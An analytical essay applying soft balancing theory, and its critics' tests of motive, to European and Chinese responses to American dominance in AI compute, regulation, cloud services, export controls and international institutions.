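# Soft balancing theory and other states' responses to American AI dominance

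## What soft balancing means, and how its critics would test it

In international relations, soft balancing means constraining a dominant power through institutions, diplomatic coalitions and economic measures, without military confrontation. Hard balancing means building up arms or forming military alliances against that power. The concept of soft balancing became prominent in 2005, when the journal *International Security* published two articles that used it to explain foreign opposition to American policy, above all to the invasion of Iraq. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Robert Pape (2005) argued that major powers had already begun to balance in this way. T.V. Paul (2005) reached a similar view with a different argument in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*. In the same issue, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that ordinary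 motives such as trade and elections explained the same behaviour.

The dispute over soft balancing now extends to AI. The United States holds most of the world's computing power for AI, and other governments want to rely on it less. Whether their efforts amount to soft balancing depends on what the term means and how anyone would recognise a case of it.

### Why no alliance formed against the United States

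Balance of power theory starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, and it assumes that each state wants to remain independent. Economies and technologies grow at uneven rates, so one state sometimes pulls ahead, and the others have reason to fear that it will eventually take their independence. They respond by arming themselves (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). Kenneth Waltz argues that unrivalled power is enough to trigger this response, but Stephen Walt thinks intentions matter too. In his view, balancing is such a heavy burden that other states will take it on only if the strong state's conduct gives them cause for alarm.

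After the Soviet Union fell in 1991, the world became unipolar, meaning that one state was far stronger than any other. Under Waltz's version of the theory, other states should have formed a coalition against the United States, but they did not. By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, yet, as Paul points out, China, France, Germany, India and Russia neither raised their own defence budgets significantly nor formed a military alliance. Russia did not react strongly even when NATO expanded into eastern Europe.

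Paul explains this by arguing that those states did not fear for their sovereignty, so they had little reason to pay for an arms race or risk a confrontation. Earlier candidates for dominance, from Philip II's Spain to Hitler's Germany, seized land, and a country that failed to stop them could disappear. The major powers of the 1990s did not expect this from the United States. Several of them had nuclear weapons, and the United States had kept out of the secessionist conflicts inside China, India and Russia. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had also shown that even a superpower cannot hold a country for long against nationalist resistance.

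It may still be uneasy. After the attacks of September 2001 the Bush administration adopted a doctrine of preventive war, and governments that had felt safe began to worry about where it would lead. In Paul's account soft balancing arises under three conditions:

- The dominant state's power and military behaviour cause growing concern but do not yet seriously threaten the sovereignty of the next rank of powers.
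- The dominant state supplies public goods, in both the economy and security, that nobody else can easily replace.
- The dominant state cannot easily retaliate, because the opposition is not overt or does not challenge it by military means.

The typical instrument of soft balancing is the United Nations Security Council. A veto there cannot stop an American invasion, but it denies the invasion legitimacy, which makes it harder for the United States to get other countries' troops for the occupation.

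Pape gives fear a larger role. The Bush administration claimed a right to attack countries that posed no observable threat, even without international support. A unipolar leader can avoid balancing for a long time if other states believe it has no aggressive aims, but once it starts preventive wars, they have to reconsider. They then face a coordination problem. No single state is strong enough to check the leader, so several have to act together, and the first to move may face the leader alone. Soft balancing gives them a less risky way to start working together.

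Pape describes four mechanisms. Territorial denial means refusing the leader the bases or transit rights it needs for a campaign. Entangling diplomacy means using the rules and procedures of international institutions to delay its plans. Economic strengthening means forming trading blocs and similar arrangements that shift economic power, and eventually the means of military power, away from the leader. Finally, states signal resolve by opposing the leader publicly and repeatedly, and so learn which of the others they could count on in a real coalition. Pape thought the stakes were high because soft balancing against Bush's wars could therefore lay the basis for hard balancing later.

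### The critics' test

Everyone in this debate accepts that other states obstruct the United States, as they did during the Cold War, when France left NATO's military command and bought up gold to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. Brooks and Wohlforth ask why they do it. They argue that if "soft balancing" is to have anything to do with balance of power theory, and not just be another name for diplomacy, it must refer to actions that a state takes to be safer from American power and would not take if the United States were less powerful.

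They then set out four rival explanations, which the concept's advocates had largely passed over.

1. Economic interest. A government may hamper American policy because it, or some industry with influence over it, stands to make money.
2. Regional security. Neighbours may cooperate against terrorism, trafficking or a failing state next door, and the United States may lose some freedom of action as a side effect.
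3. Policy disputes and bargaining. A government may sincerely think a particular American policy is wrong, and may want more leverage for the next disagreement as well. (Policy bargaining, in this sense, means pressing a dominant state over what it does, without seeing its power as the threat.)
4. Domestic politics. Standing up to Washington may win votes, whatever the leader thinks of American power.

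Brooks and Wohlforth do not expect any one motive to explain everything, so they offer two guidelines for judging how much each motive matters relative to the others. The first is whether the measure is significant. It must promise to do something to constrain the United States or shift power away from it, so symbolic gestures do not count. The second is how much a government will give up of its other goals to constrain the United States. Many politicians say they want a multipolar world, but they also want growth and good relations with Washington.

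The guidelines are based on conduct because speeches are poor evidence of motive. Each of the four rival motives gives a leader some reason to talk about balancing. A politician chasing votes will not admit that motive, a ministry trying to sell reactors may prefer to speak of checking American power, and a government that wants concessions gains by looking like a potential adversary. A state that really was balancing might also keep quiet about it.

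### Iraq, read both ways

In September 2002 President Bush asked the United Nations for action against Iraq. France and Russia objected to the first American draft because it implicitly allowed the use of force. In November the Security Council settled on resolution 1441, which brought back weapons inspectors and warned of "serious consequences". When the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a further resolution in February 2003 to open the way to war, France, Germany and Russia said they would not let it pass. China took the same position a day later. France and Germany had meanwhile delayed NATO's help for Turkey, from which American forces hoped to invade, and a summit of 52 African countries had endorsed President Chirac's position.

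Paul sees this as soft balancing in its pure form. States that did not fear an American attack on themselves worked together through institutions to restrain a use of power that they thought would lead to others like it. They failed to prevent the war, but on his account they made it less legitimate, made the occupation harder to staff, and in June 2004 obtained a resolution that returned partial sovereignty to an Iraqi government.

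Brooks and Wohlforth examine the same months country by country. In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had a dismal economic record and was heading for defeat in the 2002 election. Advisers told him that he had to win back two left-wing groups with strong antiwar views, and Vice President Cheney's speech in late August calling for preventive war gave him an opportunity to do so. Schröder refused to support force even with the Security Council's approval, which would be a strange position if he wanted to bind the United States to the Council. He also never described his policy as balancing.

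Pape treated Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory as soft balancing, and it looks like a textbook case of territorial denial. But the Turkish prime minister had agreed to the American plan and asked parliament to approve it. More members voted for the motion than against it, but nineteen abstained, which left it three votes short of the majority of those present that Turkish rules required. Some members may not have known the rule. The army and the main opposition party had stood aside because they assumed the motion would pass without them, and the generals tried afterwards to reverse the result.

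Russia had at stake a Lukoil oil development contract valued at some $12 billion and about $8 billion in Iraqi debt. President Putin did not commit himself until Chirac persuaded him that France and Germany would lead the opposition, which meant Russia stood to lose little diplomatically. Russia continued to cooperate with Washington on intelligence, arms control and Afghanistan throughout. By the guideline on price, Russia scores close to zero.

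France is the hard case for the critics, because its leaders talked about a multipolar world and it had a Security Council veto. Brooks and Wohlforth rest their argument on what France did before January 2003. It accepted that force might be necessary if the Council approved, readied the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, and opened staff talks with the American command about sending perhaps 15,000 troops. A state trying to check American power would hardly prepare to help extend it into the Persian Gulf. France also tried to avoid a confrontation at the United Nations. When Chirac learned that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found, France offered to voice its disapproval and stand aside if Washington stopped seeking a second resolution. Bush declined because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed the resolution at home.

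The critics' evidence on Germany and Turkey is very strong, and Paul concedes part of it, reporting that Schröder used the crisis to win re-election. The French evidence is more open to argument. Paul claimed that these states wanted American power tied to institutions, and France's willingness to fight with a mandate and its objection to war without one fit that claim rather well. But in 1999 France backed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a Security Council mandate, because it agreed with the aim. The Council's authority seems to have mattered to France mainly when it also served French policy, as one would expect from a state that was bargaining.

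Bargaining is the motive that most resembles soft balancing, so Brooks and Wohlforth add a prediction to separate them. If American power shrank, or the United States withdrew from the world, states that were balancing would have less to fear and should put less effort into gaining power relative to it. States that were bargaining would not have that reason to relax, and might even do more because they would have to handle problems the United States used to handle for them. European governments in the early 2000s, for example, wanted better military forces partly because they expected the United States to do less in places like the Balkans.

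This test is demanding, perhaps too demanding. Researchers cannot reduce American power to check the prediction, so in practice it is a thought experiment, and its answer depends on how well one already knows the motives. The test also requires a direct security threat, which leaves little room for the kind of case Paul had in mind, where concern is growing but sovereignty is safe. Still, researchers can check any measure against the four explanations and two guidelines, and a measure that passes should count as more than diplomacy.

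### The reply to the critics

Lieber and Alexander (2005), the other sceptics in the 2005 issue, argued in *Waiting for Balancing* that soft balancing was hard to define and seemed identical to traditional diplomatic friction. They thought most states had no motive to balance, hard or soft, because American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups.

Twenty years later Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, answered that day-to-day friction is not soft balancing. They reserve the term for a concerted effort to blunt and delegitimise a power's threatening policies. Their definition comes from Paul's 2018 book, *Restraining Great Powers*, which describes soft balancing as an effort to check a state's power or its aggressive policies. The tools are informal diplomatic ententes, economic sanctions and international institutions, and the aim is to make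 the state's aggressive actions less legitimate and its strategic goals harder to reach. States also use these tools for other purposes. Using them counts as soft balancing only if states do so "deliberately and consistently", over a period of time, against a threatening power. A large country that sanctions a small one as punishment is therefore not soft balancing. Paul and colleagues add, fairly, that a failed effort can still be soft balancing, since hard balancing often fails as well.

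Because the definition requires sustained effort, a single veto or an angry summit no longer qualifies. The requirement does much less to exclude bargaining, since a government that wants leverage over many years will also act deliberately and consistently. France's long defence of the Security Council fits the wording whether it is read as balancing or bargaining. The definition also doesn't specify how long the effort must last, or how to tell an aggressive policy from one that other states merely dislike. The political scientist Steve Chan had raised a related problem in *Roundtable 10-29* (Jervis, Chan and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the 2018 book. He asked how to classify a Chinese abstention that lets a United Nations resolution through, if a Chinese veto is soft balancing. Chan wanted to know which behaviour the concept rules out before anyone tested hypotheses with it.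 Paul and colleagues themselves say that what counts as soft balancing is unsettled, even among scholars who use the term, and that the first generation defined it too loosely.

Pape lists economic strengthening as a mechanism of soft balancing, but Paul's 2018 definition mentions only sanctions as an economic tool. This difference matters for technology because a government that pays for its own data centres to escape dependence on American ones could be soft balancing by Pape's standard but pursuing only industrial policy by Paul's.

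### How dominant the United States is in AI

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two measures of the American position. The first is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of such chips, and China had 15 percent. The second is the number of notable models in 2024, which was forty for the United States, fifteen for China and three for Europe.

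The size of the American lead depends on the measure. A lead of five to one in compute is close to what scholars meant by unipolarity in the 1990s. In models the lead was less than three to one, and Segal describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", with the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the technology. Much of the American lead also belongs to private companies, which Segal thinks could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Balance of power theory offers little insight into this kind of dependence on companies.

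Soft balancing does not strictly need a unipolar world. Paul's 2018 book traces it back to the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, when there were several great powers. But a second leading power changes other countries' choices. A country that worries about American control of AI can turn to Chinese models, keep ties with both suppliers to avoid depending on either (hedging), or align itself with Washington for protection or benefits (bandwagoning). If AI has two leading powers, China is one of them, and it may be trying to limit American power in order to take the lead itself.

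## The European Union: rules for American AI and a European alternative

The European Union has responded to American dominance in AI by regulating the companies that offer AI models in Europe and, more recently, by trying to build up European suppliers of cloud computing and chips. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, does not call either policy soft balancing, so applying the term is an interpretation. An earlier European project shows how easily such an interpretation can be mistaken.

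### The precedent in defence

Around 2000, EU members began planning military forces that could act without the United States. They announced a rapid reaction force of 60,000, a defence agency and later "battle groups" of 1,500 soldiers each. Many analysts saw this as soft balancing, since European officials sometimes said the forces would give the EU a larger role in global security. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded instead that the Europeans were preparing for the United States to leave. They quote Nicole Gnesotto, then director of the EU's Institute for Security Studies, who wrote that American involvement in crises where America had no vital interest was "no longer guaranteed".

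The members were also unwilling to pay for a real counterweight. Their combined defence spending fell while their leaders talked more about defence, and for three decades the United States had spent three times as much on military research and development as all of them together. The rapid reaction force was a pool of national units that the EU could use only by unanimous decision. Peacekeeping units also took money that might have gone into weapons to rival American ones. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that some politicians still spoke of checking American power because European voters liked the idea of an independent foreign policy but not paying for it, and balancing language made the expense easier to defend.

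### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Act is modeled on product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Legislators later added duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products like chatbots.

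Those duties have applied since August 2025, wherever the provider is based. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations has it. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

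The EU has been less firm about its rules for high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on these dates in May 2026. The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers.

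American power had little to do with the Act's origins. Its stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission has since written that the Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The negotiations of late 2023 are better evidence than either statement. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models, partly because they feared the rules would hurt European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Governments trying to constrain American AI would have welcomed rules whose burden fell mostly on American companies. These three put their own companies first, an economic motive that Brooks and Wohlforth list among the rival explanations to soft balancing.

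The Act gives European regulators information about American models and some power over the companies that make them. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported at the Brussels research centre CERRE, treats the Act as strong state control in a market where a few companies hold most of the power. On that view, the EU is countering companies, whereas balance of power theory is about states. But it is hard to separate the companies from the state when the American government treats a fine on an American company as an attack on the United States.

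### Tariff threats and the price of regulation

In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported. The next month American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first law restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and business customers, and the second covers online content.

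Days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for how it ranked search results and for "anti-steering", or stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices, and said a tariff might follow, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026).

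The Commission must have known that the fine could bring retaliation, so it accepted some risk to enforce its rules. But the dispute was about search and app stores, and the AI Act has not yet faced a comparable test. Elsewhere, the EU has been loosening its rules. Besides postponing the high-risk provisions, the member states agreed in October 2026 to simplify the law on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

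It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Washington. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that the United States has stepped up pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. European companies also wanted lighter rules, as did Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped much of the Commission's agenda. The EU's motive may not matter much for the guideline on price. If the EU gave way to avoid tariffs, it judged constraining American companies too costly, and if it gave way to help its own industry, it put growth first.

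By late November some leaders seemed readier to confront Trump. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, described them as open to a fight over a digital tax. President Macron pointed out that France had supported such a tax since 2018. That support has lasted through changes of president in Washington, so the tax looks more like part of a long-running policy dispute than a response to American power in AI.

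### Europe's dependence on American cloud services

Regulation does little to change who owns the computers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law separate from the AI Act, reports that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of the market. The gap is wider still in Segal's count of notable AI models. European Parliament Research adds that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software.

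The proposed law is part of the Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented on 3 June 2026. The package also contains a second bill (Chips Act 2.0), a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in energy. The chips bill would support advanced design and manufacturing and limit permitting to twelve months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026).

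The cloud bill aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Member states would set aside zones where data centres get permits faster, and the Commission could name "frontier AI priority projects" that receive computing time. Each member state would also assess which public activities matter for public order, and how much harm could result from foreign access to their data or an interruption of service. It would then assign each of those activities to one of the top three of four "assurance levels", and public bodies could buy only cloud services recognised at the required levels. A public body that had to change provider because of an assessment would have at most twelve months to do so.

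The effect of this on American companies would depend on how many activities are placed at each level. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports the Commission's estimates, which are based on discussions with three public authorities.

| Assurance level | Estimated share of public-sector uses | Can American providers qualify? |
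|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Generally yes, with services they already offer |
| 2 | 20% | Possibly, if they show that no foreign state can interfere |
| 3 | 9% | Generally no, unless the Commission recognises their home country |
| 4 | 1% | No |

American companies could therefore compete for up to 90 percent of these uses. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a policy organisation, concludes that the Commission is basing access on how sensitive the work is, not trying to exclude them from Europe. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, still called the bill discriminatory on the day it appeared, in a statement titled *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026).

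The package's financial figures are mostly targets for public and private investment combined. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). The Commission expects private investors to supply much of this, with public money as an anchor. The main public source would be a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028–2034.

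As of 18 November 2026, the cloud bill was still going through the EU's legislative process. None of its requirements were in force, and Parliament and the member states could still change them.

### Fear of being cut off, or industrial policy

In support of the cloud bill, the Commission warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision" and that foreign laws can compel companies to hand over data held in Europe. It never gave this reason for the AI Act. The second warning fits the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, said that law would make level 3 very difficult for American companies to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in the European Commission's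 *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

Europeans had in mind a May 2025 Associated Press report that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court.

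As in the defence case, Europeans worry about losing something the United States provides. But an American government that ordered companies to cut off a European ministry would be using its power against Europe, whereas one that stopped policing the Balkans would be using its power less. Brooks and Wohlforth predict that a balancing state relaxes when the United States withdraws. This prediction is hard to apply to cloud services, because withdrawing the service is itself the threat. A better question is whether the EU would want the top two levels if no foreign government could order a provider to hand over data or stop its service. It probably would not, because the rules for those levels are designed around that danger.

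The rest of the bill would make sense without any such danger. Its legal basis is two treaty articles, on the internal market and on industrial competitiveness. The idea came from Draghi, who argued that computing capacity and AI would raise long-term growth. Virkkunen gave the Parliament both reasons in June, saying that Europe must secure digital independence and establish long-term technological leadership, AK Europa reported. In November, members of the Parliament likewise wanted the act both to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and to help its technology companies compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

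Treaty articles are weak evidence of motive, because the EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and the Commission would have needed a market or industrial basis whatever it wanted. The mixture of aims is better evidence, because a politician who wants subsidies for European companies has good reason to talk about sovereignty, just as earlier leaders justified defence spending by talking about checking American power. The evidence for a direct electoral motive is weaker, and none of it is as clear as Schröder's 2002 campaign in Germany.

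### Whether the measures would change anything

The cloud bill does rather poorly by the guideline on significance. The Commission wants European providers to have 30 percent of the market by 2035, but Agence Europe reports that the Commission's own scenarios for that year range from 10 to 17 percent, with 15 percent as the baseline. A baseline in an EU impact assessment normally assumes no new law, so these figures probably show what would happen without the bill, which would have to produce almost all of the increase. One of its tools is a rule that public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services must give bidders credit for contributing to the European industry, but the credit must be "ancillary and not decisive".

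Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the bill to preserve the status quo. Activities at level 1 would never go through the full risk assessment, and level 2 allows "sovereign cloud" arrangements that involve American companies. The bill also leaves hardware out of its assessment of sovereignty, so a European cloud company could reach the highest level while running entirely on American-designed chips. This is a serious gap in a policy meant to reduce dependence in AI.

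The price is modest too. Agence Europe puts the estimated cost of moving systems and setting up a shared public cloud at between €820 million and €4.4 billion. The Commission expects public authorities to save between €21 billion and €61 billion over ten years, largely through joint purchasing. If those estimates are right, the policy would save the EU money overall, so it is little evidence of how much the EU would sacrifice to limit American leverage. An authority could also ignore the required level where meeting it would bring "disproportionate cost". American retaliation could make the policy more costly, but the EU has not yet had to choose between the proposed law and its exports.

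### Two readings of European policy

A defender of soft balancing can point out that the EU is using law and public purchasing to reduce the harm an American president could do by cutting off services. This fits Pape's idea of economic strengthening and Paul's picture of states that are uneasy about a dominant power but do not fear for their survival. The measures can reduce that harm without producing a European rival to Amazon or Microsoft. If defence ministries and courts could keep working during a dispute, a threat to cut off their cloud services would lose much of its force.

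The other reading is that Europe is regulating its market and subsidising its industry, as it did before anyone worried about American AI, and that sovereignty is now the most persuasive justification for doing so. This reading explains the AI Act better. It also explains most of the sovereignty package, including the faster permits, the investment targets and the large share of public contracts that stays open to American companies.

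Anders Wivel, who helped to restate the theory in 2025, argues that the EU uses institutions as a standing form of soft balancing. This view fits the EU, whose influence comes more from permanent rules and joint decisions than from single acts of opposition. A common market makes it harder for a stronger country to pressure members one at a time, whatever the motive for any particular law. But if that effect is enough to count as soft balancing, so does nearly everything the EU does in common, including rules it would have adopted without a dominant power. The AI Act does not meet the 2025 definition, which requires a deliberate effort against a threatening power.

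Levels 3 and 4 of the cloud bill come closer, because they exclude companies based on which foreign governments can give them orders. But they cover only an estimated 10 percent of public uses, and the Commission could let a foreign country's companies qualify at level 3 by recognising that country as trustworthy. Irion warns that giving the Commission such powers exposes the system to geopolitical pressure. If Washington threatened tariffs to gain recognition, the EU would have to decide how much economic harm it would accept to keep American companies excluded.

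## China: new institutions, trade controls and freely downloadable models

China is the only country close to the United States in AI, and it is the main target of American restrictions on the technology. Its responses include a new international organisation, controls on trade in minerals and chips, and AI models that anyone can download. Chinese officials do not call these measures soft balancing, so applying the term is again an interpretation. Twenty years earlier, the theory's critics examined China's partnerships and found much less balancing than the speeches about them suggested.

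### Russia's partnerships with China and India

In the early 2000s, Russia's "strategic partnerships" with China and India looked like strong evidence for soft balancing. Russia sold both countries weapons that its own forces could not use, which shifted some military power away from the United States. Russia and China also promoted the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a regional security body that excluded the United States.

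Brooks and Wohlforth agreed that Russia's arms sales to China shifted power but disputed the motive. Russia's defence industry was producing less than a third of its 1992 output, and in 2001 only a tenth of its firms had orders from the Russian state. Exports supported hundreds of thousands of workers and dozens of cities. They argued that Russia would be just as eager to sell if the United States cut its defence spending by two-thirds. China bought the weapons partly because of American military support for Taiwan, but it had wanted a stronger position there since 1949, long before the world became unipolar. The friendship treaty that Russia and China signed in 2001 had no mutual defence clause, and neither country did anything under it that seriously damaged its relations with Washington.

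The SCO's first task was to settle old border disputes between China and the former Soviet republics. Its members then turned to countering separatists and Islamist militants, and announced a counterterrorism centre but committed few resources to it. In late 2001 the United States dealt with the dangers that the SCO had been unable to handle. The American campaign in Afghanistan, which Russia and China supported, toppled the Taliban and weakened a guerrilla group that threatened Uzbekistan.

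Burgess (2019) still described Russia as leading a soft-balancing campaign, and pointed out that both the SCO and the BRICS group of emerging economies excluded the United States. But membership is weak evidence of a group's purpose, since neighbours with a common border problem have no particular reason to invite a country on another continent.

### Kai He's institutional balancing

Kai He, who helped to restate soft balancing theory in 2025, had earlier proposed a narrower concept, institutional balancing, to describe rivalry inside and between international organisations. In He's account, states that depend on each other economically find military balancing too expensive, so they compete through multilateral bodies. They can bring a rival into an organisation and use its rules to constrain the rival (inclusive balancing), or keep the rival out and strengthen cooperation among the rest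 (exclusive balancing). Southeast Asian governments have done both. The ASEAN Regional Forum includes the United States and China, while ASEAN Plus Three includes China, Japan and South Korea but not the United States.

The concept of institutional balancing suits China because a state does not have to feel threatened to practise it. States can use institutions to gain power as well as security, so a rising power with hopes of leading can do this as easily as a weaker state that wants to be left alone. For the same reason, showing that China uses institutions this way does not answer Brooks and Wohlforth's question about motive.

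### What China is responding to

In October 2022 the United States Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It said China could use the chips for weapons and military planning. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed slower chips that stayed under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover those. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need in large quantities. The controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology.

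The Trump administration has since loosened part of this system. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The department kept a presumption of refusal for the newer Blackwell chips.

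Losing access to American technology is a real danger for China but a largely hypothetical one for Europe. The American government has changed the terms of chip sales several times, so a Chinese company that buys a permitted chip cannot be sure of buying the next one.

### The UN resolution and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's first diplomatic success came at the United Nations, where on 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It calls for training, shared knowledge and a non-discriminatory business environment. The last of these is easy to read as a complaint about export controls. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States. It is not binding, and by the guideline on significance it hardly counts as soft balancing, since the United States would not have co-sponsored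 a text that constrained it much.

A resolution on AI capacity-building gave China a theme to organise around. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) welcomed it in September 2025 and supported a core role for the United Nations (GMT8 Press, 2025). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).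 By November there were 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry was still speaking of bringing the organisation into operation, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

WAICO's members are mostly developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya. The list has no EU countries, and it also lacks India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India belongs to the SCO but is also missing from its leaders' declaration on AI. The declaration, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine member states, all of which have joined WAICO.

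WAICO's powers are modest. SESEC describes a Council that takes decisions, can admit observers and can set up working groups, and a Secretariat that carries the decisions out. The organisation has three priorities:

- building AI capacity in developing countries, through training, joint research and wider access to the technology;
- matching supply with demand, which includes industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects;
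- supporting the United Nations' work on AI.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's tasks. None of these tasks would allow WAICO to stop an American export control or bind an American company.

President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A commentary in the state newspaper 经济日报, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), said that developing countries were badly under-represented in AI governance. The complaint is fair, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar one at the launch, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

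Outside observers see WAICO as a rival structure. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and regards it as the product of years of Chinese work on alternative institutions.

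WAICO is harder to classify in He's terms than its membership suggests. Any state may join, so the agreement does not shut out the United States as ASEAN Plus Three does. But China hosts the organisation, the United States, its main rival, is not a member, and most members have little AI capability of their own. China's choice of partners and agenda therefore looks like exclusive institutional balancing. WAICO could bring China real influence if members adopted Chinese technical standards, which would make Chinese products easier for their governments and companies to use and American products harder. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt those standards.

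Chinese companies would gain from the same outcome, and WAICO's promise to match supply with demand sounds rather like trade promotion. China can also easily afford the 5,000 training places that Xi promised developing countries over five years. So far WAICO meets neither of the critics' guidelines. It might eventually meet the first, but not the second, because hosting a popular organisation will never require much sacrifice.

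### Rare earths as a bargaining tool

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for seven of them. Manufacturers soon ran short of magnets. Ford stopped making one model in Chicago for a week in May, and some European parts suppliers closed production lines. China resumed approvals after talks in June, and the United States lifted its recent limits on selling chip-design software to China.

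On 9 October 2025 the ministry added five more metals to its export controls and announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. It would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. The rules closely resembled the American chip controls, which also apply to products outside the United States.

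China's October rules came ten days after the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended those rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year. The licence requirements introduced in April remained in place.

Of all China's measures, the trade controls had the most obvious effect on the United States. They also fit much of Paul's 2018 definition of soft balancing, because they are an economic instrument aimed at policies that China considers aggressive. But the sequence looks like policy bargaining, since China imposed the controls after particular American decisions and relaxed them when it got particular concessions. It could have kept the October rules as a lasting check on American chipmaking, but it exchanged them for a suspension.

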